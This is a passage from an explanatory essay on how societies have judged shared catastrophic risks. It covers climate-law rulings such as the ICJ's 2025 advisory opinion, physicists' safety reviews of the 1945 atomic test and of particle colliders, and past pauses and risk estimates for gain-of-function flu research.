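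Whether the system is equitable is a separate question. In 1993 the philosopher Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions, which people cannot avoid if they are to eat, cook and keep warm, from luxury emissions. Shue objected to plans that would make the cheapest cuts first. Stopping a poor farmer from growing rice, which releases methane, might cost less than getting a rich commuter out of a car, but that doesn't make it fair. Shue had written a year earlier that even in an emergency people pawn the jewellery before they sell the blankets. Shue wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum allowance of emissions that no market could take away.

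The distinction doesn't settle every case. A lorry driver in Ohio can't easily give up diesel, and a flight may be for a holiday or a funeral. But most of today's emissions are not needed to keep people alive, so the appeal to poverty doesn't justify them. World Bank researchers calculated in 2023 that lifting everyone out of extreme poverty would add only about 5% to the world's emissions. Giving everyone a comfortable standard of living would add much more, so the figure is no reason to tell poor countries that they have enough.

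People also need energy rather than emissions as such, as Shue stressed in later work. The UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made around the time of the Paris Agreement. In 1990, a government building a coal plant could say that its people had no affordable alternative, but today it has to show that this is still true. Some can, because solar farms need a lot of money upfront and poor countries borrow at high interest rates.

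Comparing people's objections one at a time leads to much the same conclusion. A family without electricity has a strong objection to a ban on the only generator it can afford, perhaps as strong as the objection of a family whose village the sea will flood. Someone who flies to Dubai to shop has no comparable objection to a ban on such flights.

### Rulings against governments

Courts have heard claims against companies, including Shell and RWE, but the cases against governments bear more directly on what states have accepted. In the best known, the environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch government. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges based this on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had argued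 that the Netherlands produced only a tiny share of the world's emissions, but the judges answered that every country has to do its part, since otherwise every country could use the same excuse. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to Switzerland in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women. It held that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life by failing to put adequate climate laws in place, including a quantified limit on national emissions. On the same day, the court rejected a case that six young people from Portugal had brought against dozens of European states. It held that a state's emissions do not bring people abroad under its jurisdiction for human rights purposes, so someone in Zambia has no claim against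 Switzerland under the European Convention on Human Rights for harm from Swiss emissions.

The other two rulings are advisory, and they better address harm across borders. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised a group of small island states that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution. It said that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them, and that complying with the Paris Agreement does not automatically satisfy that duty. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in an opinion published in July 2025. It recognised a human right to a healthy climate, and a narrow majority found that no treaty or custom can permit conduct that irreversibly damages the ecosystems that life depends on.

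Such rulings don't always change policy. Two months after the Swiss judgment, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

### The opinion of July 2025

The largest case started with a group of law students in the Pacific in 2019, according to Northeastern Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu's government took up their idea, and in March 2023 the General Assembly put two questions to the International Court of Justice, which had considered nuclear weapons in 1996. The first was what international law requires states to do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, for present and future generations. The second was what legal consequences states face if they have caused significant harm, with respect to vulnerable countries such as small islands and to people alive now or later.

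The Court received 91 written statements, far more than in the nuclear case, and answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the full text.

Several large emitters, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, wanted the judges to rely wholly or mainly on the climate treaties. These are the Framework Convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement. Supporters described the treaties as a careful compromise that took priority over more general rules, under the principle that lawyers call *lex specialis*. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, nobody can punish a country for missing it, and any member can leave at a year's notice. If no other law applied, states would in effect have agreed among themselves how much danger to impose.

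The Court rejected the argument. A special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or if the states that made the special rule intended it to, and the Court found neither a conflict nor any sign of that intention. The treaties refer to other rules, and the governments that negotiated them knew what other law existed and could have excluded it. Human rights law, the law of the sea and customary law therefore still apply.

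The most important customary rule is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It goes back to an arbitration that ended in 1941, over a Canadian smelter whose fumes had drifted into the United States. Some governments told the Court that the duty covers only harm that passes directly from one country to another, as those fumes did, and not a worldwide process with countless causes. The judges answered by quoting the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court had not outlawed the weapons in that opinion, but it had recognised a general duty to respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control, and that passage helped to establish duties about carbon dioxide.

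A risk of harm is enough to trigger the duty, which becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. The judges called climate change "a quintessentially universal risk to all States". They held that the duty applies even when a particular state's share of the damage is hard to work out.

States must show due diligence, which means using all the means at their disposal to prevent the harm, even if they don't succeed. For the climate, the Court called this standard "stringent". A government needs laws that can achieve deep and rapid cuts in emissions, and it must enforce them on private companies as well as public bodies. It has to look for the relevant science and cannot use uncertainty as a reason to wait. Before it approves a particularly large source of emissions, it should assess the effect on the climate, possibly including the emissions from fuel that customers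 will burn later. Rich countries must do more than poor ones, but the standard rises as a country develops, and a lack of means never excuses a state completely.

The Court also gave states less freedom under the Paris Agreement than some of them had claimed. A country writes its own pledge, but the pledge must represent the most it can do, and all the pledges together must be able to meet the temperature goal. The judges took that goal to be 1.5°C because the countries in the agreement had come to treat it as their main target.

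The judges held that a state may commit a wrongful act if it fails to protect the climate from emissions, including by producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them or subsidising them. A state that produces fossil fuels therefore cannot avoid responsibility just because its customers burn them. The judges added that the wrong is the breach of the duty, not the emission itself. This matters for the argument from precedent because it means a government may lawfully let people heat their homes with gas only if it is making a serious effort to replace the gas.

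States owe these duties to all other states, so a country that has suffered no particular damage can still accuse another of breaking them. It can demand that the offender stop the breach and compensate the victims, but it cannot collect anything for itself. A country that has suffered damage can pursue any one of the states responsible without having to sue them all.

Winning compensation would be harder. The claimant needs to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. For example, it would have to establish that climate change caused a particular flood and how much a particular state's wrongdoing contributed to it. The Court thought this would be more difficult than for local pollution, but not impossible. A state that lost might have to restore an ecosystem, rebuild roads, pay money or apologise. If the evidence didn't allow an exact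 figure, a court could still award a reasonable lump sum.

The opinion left much undecided. The judges did not find that any country had broken the law or say how far each must cut its emissions. They also left open when the duties began, although by the IPCC's count about 58% of all emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came before 1990. They did not treat the polluter-pays principle as law between states. Whether individuals can bring claims depends on the treaty they rely on. The opinion also creates no new way to bring a case. The United States, China and Russia do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction, so Vanuatu would face the same obstacle in suing them as the Marshall Islands did in most of its nuclear disarmament cases.

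The opinion also does not require anyone's consent. A state planning something that could cause significant harm may have to notify other countries and consult them in good faith, but Tuvalu can't veto a coal mine in Australia. The Court assumed that states will continue to endanger one another to some extent, and asked whether each is doing enough to reduce the danger. This standard is closer to Steigleder's demand for a sufficient reason than to informed consent.

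### Why practice counted for less than in 1996

In 1996 a few dozen states' policy of nuclear deterrence was enough to keep a complete ban on nuclear weapons from becoming law, but in 2025 the fact that every state emits greenhouse gases excused none of them. What governments had said about their own conduct partly explains the difference. The nuclear powers claimed a right to practise deterrence and protected it with exceptions when they signed treaties. Emitters disputed which rules bound them and how strictly, but the states taking part generally agreed that there is a duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Since 1992 nearly all of them had also belonged to a treaty whose stated aim is to prevent dangerous interference with the climate.

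In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the Court explained that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, its defence confirms the rule. Similarly, a driver who says he was speeding to reach a hospital accepts that there is a speed limit. By this reasoning, emissions that governments describe as a problem cannot establish a right to emit.

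The two opinions differ less than they seem to, though. Opponents of nuclear weapons wanted a complete prohibition, while the duty of prevention requires only serious effort. If Vanuatu had asked the Court to declare all fossil fuel use illegal, state practice would very likely have defeated that request too. The 1996 judges also refused to read environmental treaties as depriving a state of its right to defend itself, and no competing right carried similar weight in 2025. Neither opinion forbids the dangerous activity altogether, but both require states to work towards ending the danger, in the nuclear case by negotiating disarmament. The 2025 opinion is much more specific about what that work involves.

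### After the opinion

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Of these, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia are the three largest oil producers in the world.

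The resolution isn't binding, but it is evidence of *opinio juris*, that is, of what governments think the law already requires. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* quotes the resolution as welcoming the opinion for clarifying "existing international law". States that voted for those words can hardly claim later that the duties were new. Maastricht University's *Taking the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change a Leap Forward* (2026) notes that the resolution also calls for specific action on energy in line with the 1.5°C goal.

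There are reasons not to read too much into the vote. Large emitters had pressed for weaker wording and got it, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026). Voting for a resolution is also much easier than closing a coal mine. Six months earlier, at the UN climate conference in Brazil, governments had failed to agree even on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Still, they were far less divided than in their first vote against nuclear weapons in 1961. In 2026 seven countries joined the United States in voting against the resolution, and the Irish Examiner's *UN backs historic climate crisis ruling, despite US attempts to stop resolution* calls the United States the biggest historical emitter.

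By then the United States had left the Paris Agreement for the second time. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and that same month the Trump administration announced that the country would also leave the Framework Convention. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that leaving the Paris Agreement would by itself cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in its warming projections.

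If the Court is right, leaving the treaties has less legal effect than it seems to, because the customary duties still apply and a country outside the treaties has to show for itself that its policies meet them. The United States also could not easily claim to be a persistent objector to the duty of prevention, which goes back to the smelter case that it brought against Canada and won.

None of this has yet had a visible effect on emissions. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief reports that fossil fuel emissions rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%, but land-use emissions fell by slightly more than enough to cancel out the total increase, partly because it was a quieter year for wildfires. The opinion came out in mid-2025, so it could hardly have changed that year's figures, but the longer record is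 not encouraging either. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Total emissions still grew more slowly than before, by 0.8% a year instead of 1.7%.

The pledges also fall far short. According to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reprints, the most ambitious path still available requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges, if kept, would reduce them by 11–15%.

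These numbers show that most governments put growth and cheap energy ahead of the climate. Someone arguing from precedent could conclude that governments really accept the emissions, whatever they sign or vote for. But a country that cuts emissions alone bears the full cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so it may keep emitting while sincerely wanting everyone to stop. This is a common reason for needing a rule, so continued emissions are poor evidence that no rule exists.

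The current position is that states may emit greenhouse gases but commit a wrong if they don't do what they reasonably can to stop, and many probably are committing that wrong. In a September 2026 report, described in Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*, UNEP called exceeding the 1.5°C limit and then removing carbon from the air "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway". UNEP still recommended this path because decades of delay had left no better option.

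## How have physicists decided whether an experiment might destroy the world?

Greenhouse emissions are certain to harm people, and governments argue about how much harm to allow. A few physics experiments, by contrast, were almost certain not to end the world, but someone had thought of a way they might. This happened before the first atomic test in 1945 and before two particle colliders started up in 2000 and 2008. Each time, physicists studied the danger, satisfied themselves that it wasn't real, and went ahead.

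### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If fusion set off by the explosion heated the nearby air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

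Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Hans Bethe did the calculation. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing the others. He said Compton never saw the figures and went on worrying.

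Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the test. Fusion adds energy to hot air, but the electrons in the air radiate energy away as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. Where the physicists were unsure, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, though by a factor of only 1.6 at about a hundred billion degrees. To start a reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to roughly that temperature. The 1945 bomb released about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed.

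The 1946 report still acknowledged that the reaction might conceivably spread in some more complicated way. Its last sentence called "further work on the subject highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured this in the 1950s, without being told the reason directly, and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

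The physicists were right by a wide margin, but in July 1945 they were relying on theory that nobody had checked by experiment. That October, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because it had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

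### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

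The story may not be accurate. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in the 1946 report that could have produced the number. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

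Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected the story, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. But Compton died in 1962, so he had little time to correct it. If the story is true, it shows how large a risk to everyone one senior scientist thought he could accept on their behalf in wartime, though not how large the danger actually was.

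A handful of physicists and officers in a secret military project made the decision. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists raised the danger with civilian leaders. Hitler did hear about the danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely, and got no clear answer. According to Nautilus, this was not why Germany failed to pursue a bomb seriously.

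Secrecy was understandable while Germany might have been building its own bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Americans heard about the question afterwards, when Bethe assured a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. The people of New Mexico also had no warning of radioactive fallout, a more ordinary danger to which the test's planners had paid little attention. The fallout spread across the east of the state, and later studies suggest that it probably caused several hundred cancers.

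At least one eminent physicist, Percy Bridgman, objected to this way of deciding. In March 1946, four months before the Navy and Army held an underwater test, he wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the argument for safety was flimsy.

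### Strangelets on Long Island

The next scare was public from the start. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the colliders, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions might produce strangelets.

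A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. It could destroy the Earth only if five conditions held: strange matter was stable, small lumps of it could carry a negative charge, the collider produced such a lump, the lump survived being slowed by surrounding matter, and it then absorbed one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt the first three, but they also wanted evidence that depended less on theory.

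Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger. Wilczek was one of them, and another, Wit Busza, led one of the experiments planned for the machine. Three physicists working with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote a separate analysis. Both groups used an argument from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. In its simplest form, it goes like this:

1. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of the collisions are at least as energetic as those in the collider.
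2. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, one of them would have consumed the Moon.
3. The Moon is still there, so such strangelets must be very rare or impossible.
4. The collider will produce far fewer collisions than the Moon has already undergone, so its chance of making even one dangerous strangelet is small.

The comparison isn't exact, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, and any strangelet would fly onward at great speed and might break up. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet moving slowly, which makes it more likely to survive. The CERN group therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in empty space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, drift into newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

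The table gives the resulting limits for RHIC's planned ten-year run, using the Brookhaven group's revised figures. The last column multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive.

| Calculation | Chance of catastrophe is below | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
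| Brookhaven, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. They are all consistent with a risk of zero, which is what Kent says current theory implies.

### Who may accept 120 deaths?

The CERN group called its limit "safe and stringent" and said the collider could run safely for 500 million years. Kent noticed that this was wrong, because a limit of 2 in a billion per year allows a better-than-even chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

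The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake when it described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects that the reviewers had asked the wrong question. If the collider were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if the collider had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

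After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring language, tightened their limits tenfold and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They still thought theory alone ruled out a catastrophe. But Kent understood that the government had approved the experiment partly because of the first version of the review, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to the uncorrected version.

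Kent's main argument is that the CERN group's limit of 2 in 100 million could not by itself show that the experiment was acceptable. No government would have allowed the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak. Kent argues that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad, because reasonable people are averse to risk and losing everyone is at least six billion times as bad as losing one person. The leader of the CERN group, Alvaro de Rújula, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

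Counting expected deaths is a reasonable way to judge the risk, but not the only one. On the *ex ante* view, which compares people's objections before anyone is hurt, each person could complain only of a 1-in-50-million chance of death over ten years. That complaint is much weaker than the one each of 120 people would have if the experiment were certain to kill them. Kent's conclusion is more secure as a point about the word "safe". The physicists had claimed that the limit made the danger negligible, but a limit that allows 120 expected deaths doesn't make it negligible.

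Kent compared the CERN group's limit with British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same caution to everyone alive would require a chance of catastrophe well below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting future generations would lower that to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. The limit was about two million times too high for even the less strict standard.

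One objection is that Kent weighs the experiment's risks but ignores its benefits, since physics sometimes leads to discoveries that save lives. Kent partly accepts this, but replies that it would be a different defence. Making it would require telling the public that the risk might not be negligible but was worth taking anyway, which nobody had done.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed another defence, which is close to an argument from precedent. It holds that an experiment might be acceptable if it adds less risk than asteroids large enough to threaten human extinction, which hit the Earth perhaps once in 100 million to a billion years. Kent objected that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. The looser version of the test requires a risk below about one in a billion a year, and the stricter version requires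 a risk far below that. The CERN group's limit of 2 in a billion a year would fail both.

Kent wanted society to agree on how much risk was acceptable before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the result to help judge it. He also thought that more research, and perhaps cautious trial runs, could have considerably lowered the upper limits on RHIC's estimated risk. Brookhaven had its own reasons to avoid delay. Its reviewers thought a delay unnecessary, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that one could have benefited CERN, which was planning similar experiments. RHIC opened in 2000 without the extra research or trial runs.

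### When the calculation itself is wrong

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the fear that a collider might create a dangerous black hole. Most physicists expected that any such black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had seen one do so. Two physicists had suggested using colliders to test Hawking's theory, and critics asked how CERN could rely on a theory that its own machine might be used to test.

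CERN reviewed the dangers of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and again in 2008. In the second year, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-step argument about the microscopic black holes it might create. First, several theories independently predict that such black holes evaporate. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would long ago have left similar ones trapped in the Earth, without harming it. Third, even stable, uncharged black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of probabilities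 below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure to 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> would hardly change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

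A 1-in-1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 biomedical papers if they all faced the scrutiny that leading ones do. The CERN group's strangelet calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Weapons designers made a serious error in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium and set off a bomb roughly two to four times as powerful as they had predicted. Its fallout contaminated Rongelap, the atoll whose councillor later addressed the International Court of Justice.

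The published version of Kent's paper also had an error, giving the Brookhaven group's weakest limit as twice its actual value. Kent corrected it in 2015. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it shows how easily a careful author can get a number wrong.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another flaw in the argument that colliders are safe because Earth has survived similar natural events. Even if such events often destroyed planets, anyone studying the question would be on a planet that had survived, so Earth's survival alone can't show that these disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using estimates of when planets form, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

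Ord and colleagues then calculated how safe the LHC would have to be if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from it. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had justified so low a figure, and that the existing report should not be treated as final.

This probably overstates the danger. A safety argument can fail without making disaster likely, since a black hole or strangelet would still need several improbable properties to do any harm. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, yet their own limit on the risk was lower than the CERN group's. But Ord and colleagues are right that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed matters most, and that particle physicists have no special expertise in estimating it. They sensibly recommended using independent arguments,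 as in the three-layer case for the LHC, because all of them would have to fail together. They also proposed having a second team try to prove that the experiment is dangerous. Kent had suggested something similar in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

CERN went ahead without such a team. In 2008 opponents asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the project, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

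### What a negligible risk can justify

Apart from Compton's reported threshold and the talk of asteroids, the physicists claimed that there was no real danger, not that they had a right to expose everyone to one. Their decisions are therefore a precedent only for people who can make and support the same claim. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe, as some builders of AI do, cannot cite them. Nor can a laboratory that makes a virus more contagious, since everyone already knows how a virus could spread.

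The collider physicists also set a better example than those who ran the 1945 test, because they published their reasoning. This allowed Kent to catch the mistakes about the Moon, and Tegmark and Bostrom to repair the argument from survival. But none of these critics could delay an experiment, and the laboratories that wanted to run the machines chose their safety reviewers. If a reviewer had found a serious danger a month before RHIC opened, the decision to stop would have rested largely with people who had spent years building it.

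## What does the restraint of gain-of-function research show?

Nobody managed to delay the colliders, but biologists have stopped experiments several times because of the risk to people outside the laboratory. Most of these halts concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as easier transmission. The halts are evidence against the claim that humanity accepts whatever risks its experts choose to run, but they were partial, and governments kept changing the rules.

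### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, and not to do the riskiest experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these conclusions into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the fears came to look exaggerated.

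People outside science had a say in at least one place. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study them. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with more precautions than NIH required, and the council made these terms law in 1977. Few communities have come closer to giving informed, collective consent to a scientific risk, though an epidemic could have spread to people outside the city, who had no say in the decision.

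### The ferret experiments

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. By 2011 two laboratories had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which genetic changes health authorities should watch for. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the American government paid for the work, which became controversial when Fouchier described it at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

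A US advisory board on biosecurity asked the researchers not to publish, because the details might help someone make a weapon. In early 2012, as *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. The pause was voluntary, and the researchers decided when to end it. It lasted about a year, and Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that it ended in January 2013, a month before the United States issued new rules. By then both papers had appeared, because the board had changed its mind after seeing revised versions.

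The next halt came from the government. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, admitted to several accidents, including the shipment of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected about 18 NIH projects. It didn't apply to vaccine development or the monitoring of natural outbreaks, and the government could only ask laboratories with other funding to join.

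### 2,000 deaths a year, or one escape in 33 billion years

Two supporters of the pause tried to work out how dangerous the research was. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance of an accident by the harm it might do:

1. American laboratories working with dangerous agents reported four infections at the second-highest safety level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.
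2. Simple models give a 5–60% chance that a worker infected with a contagious new flu would start a worldwide outbreak. The chance of a pandemic is therefore about 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year.
3. Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's people. A new strain might kill between 1% and 60% of those it infected.
4. With seven billion people in the world, that comes to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

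The paper mistakenly gives the lowest death toll from such a pandemic as 2 million. Its own inputs give about 17 million, and only that number leads to 2,000 expected deaths.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Laboratories that alter flu viruses often take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the accident rate look too low, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

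Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports and concluded that a virus would escape from his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates of the yearly chance differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks down this difference for a laboratory with ten staff, like Fouchier's, and includes the replies Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) published alongside his letter.

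| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| No reported infection was viral, and his laboratory has 10 staff, not the average 34 | 14 | Viruses have infected laboratory workers in other countries, and many infections go unreported |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The vaccine may not work on an altered virus, and the accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
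| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | The true figure is probably 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and again someone has to notice |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The studies were supposed to predict what would spread among people |

Fouchier's estimate divides the risk by 100,000 to account for safety measures, a factor he got by multiplying three round numbers, one 10 and two 100s. He admitted that nobody knew exactly how much individual measures help, but he called his guesses conservative. Without those three numbers, his method would allow up to a 1-in-330,000 chance each year of an escape that spreads. At the death tolls Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, that would mean about 50 to 5,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Leaving the three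 numbers out completely is unfair to Fouchier, since sealed cabinets and quarantine surely help, but his conclusion that the risk is negligible depends heavily on them.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. In the CDC's accidents, staff sent out dangerous material believing it was harmless. People who received an altered flu virus that way might not be vaccinated, and nobody would know to treat or quarantine them, so most of the safeguards would fail together. The formula from the collider debate, which accounts for the chance that an argument is flawed, applies here too. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument fails in a way like this, and the yearly risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 1 in 10,000, the total yearly risk is at least one in a million, more than 30,000 times his estimate.

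Fouchier had a better point about the accident record. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that American laboratories reported 11 infections of all kinds between 2004 and 2010, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The Beijing outbreak reached people who had never worked in the laboratory. Flu is harder to contain than SARS because people can pass it on before they feel ill.

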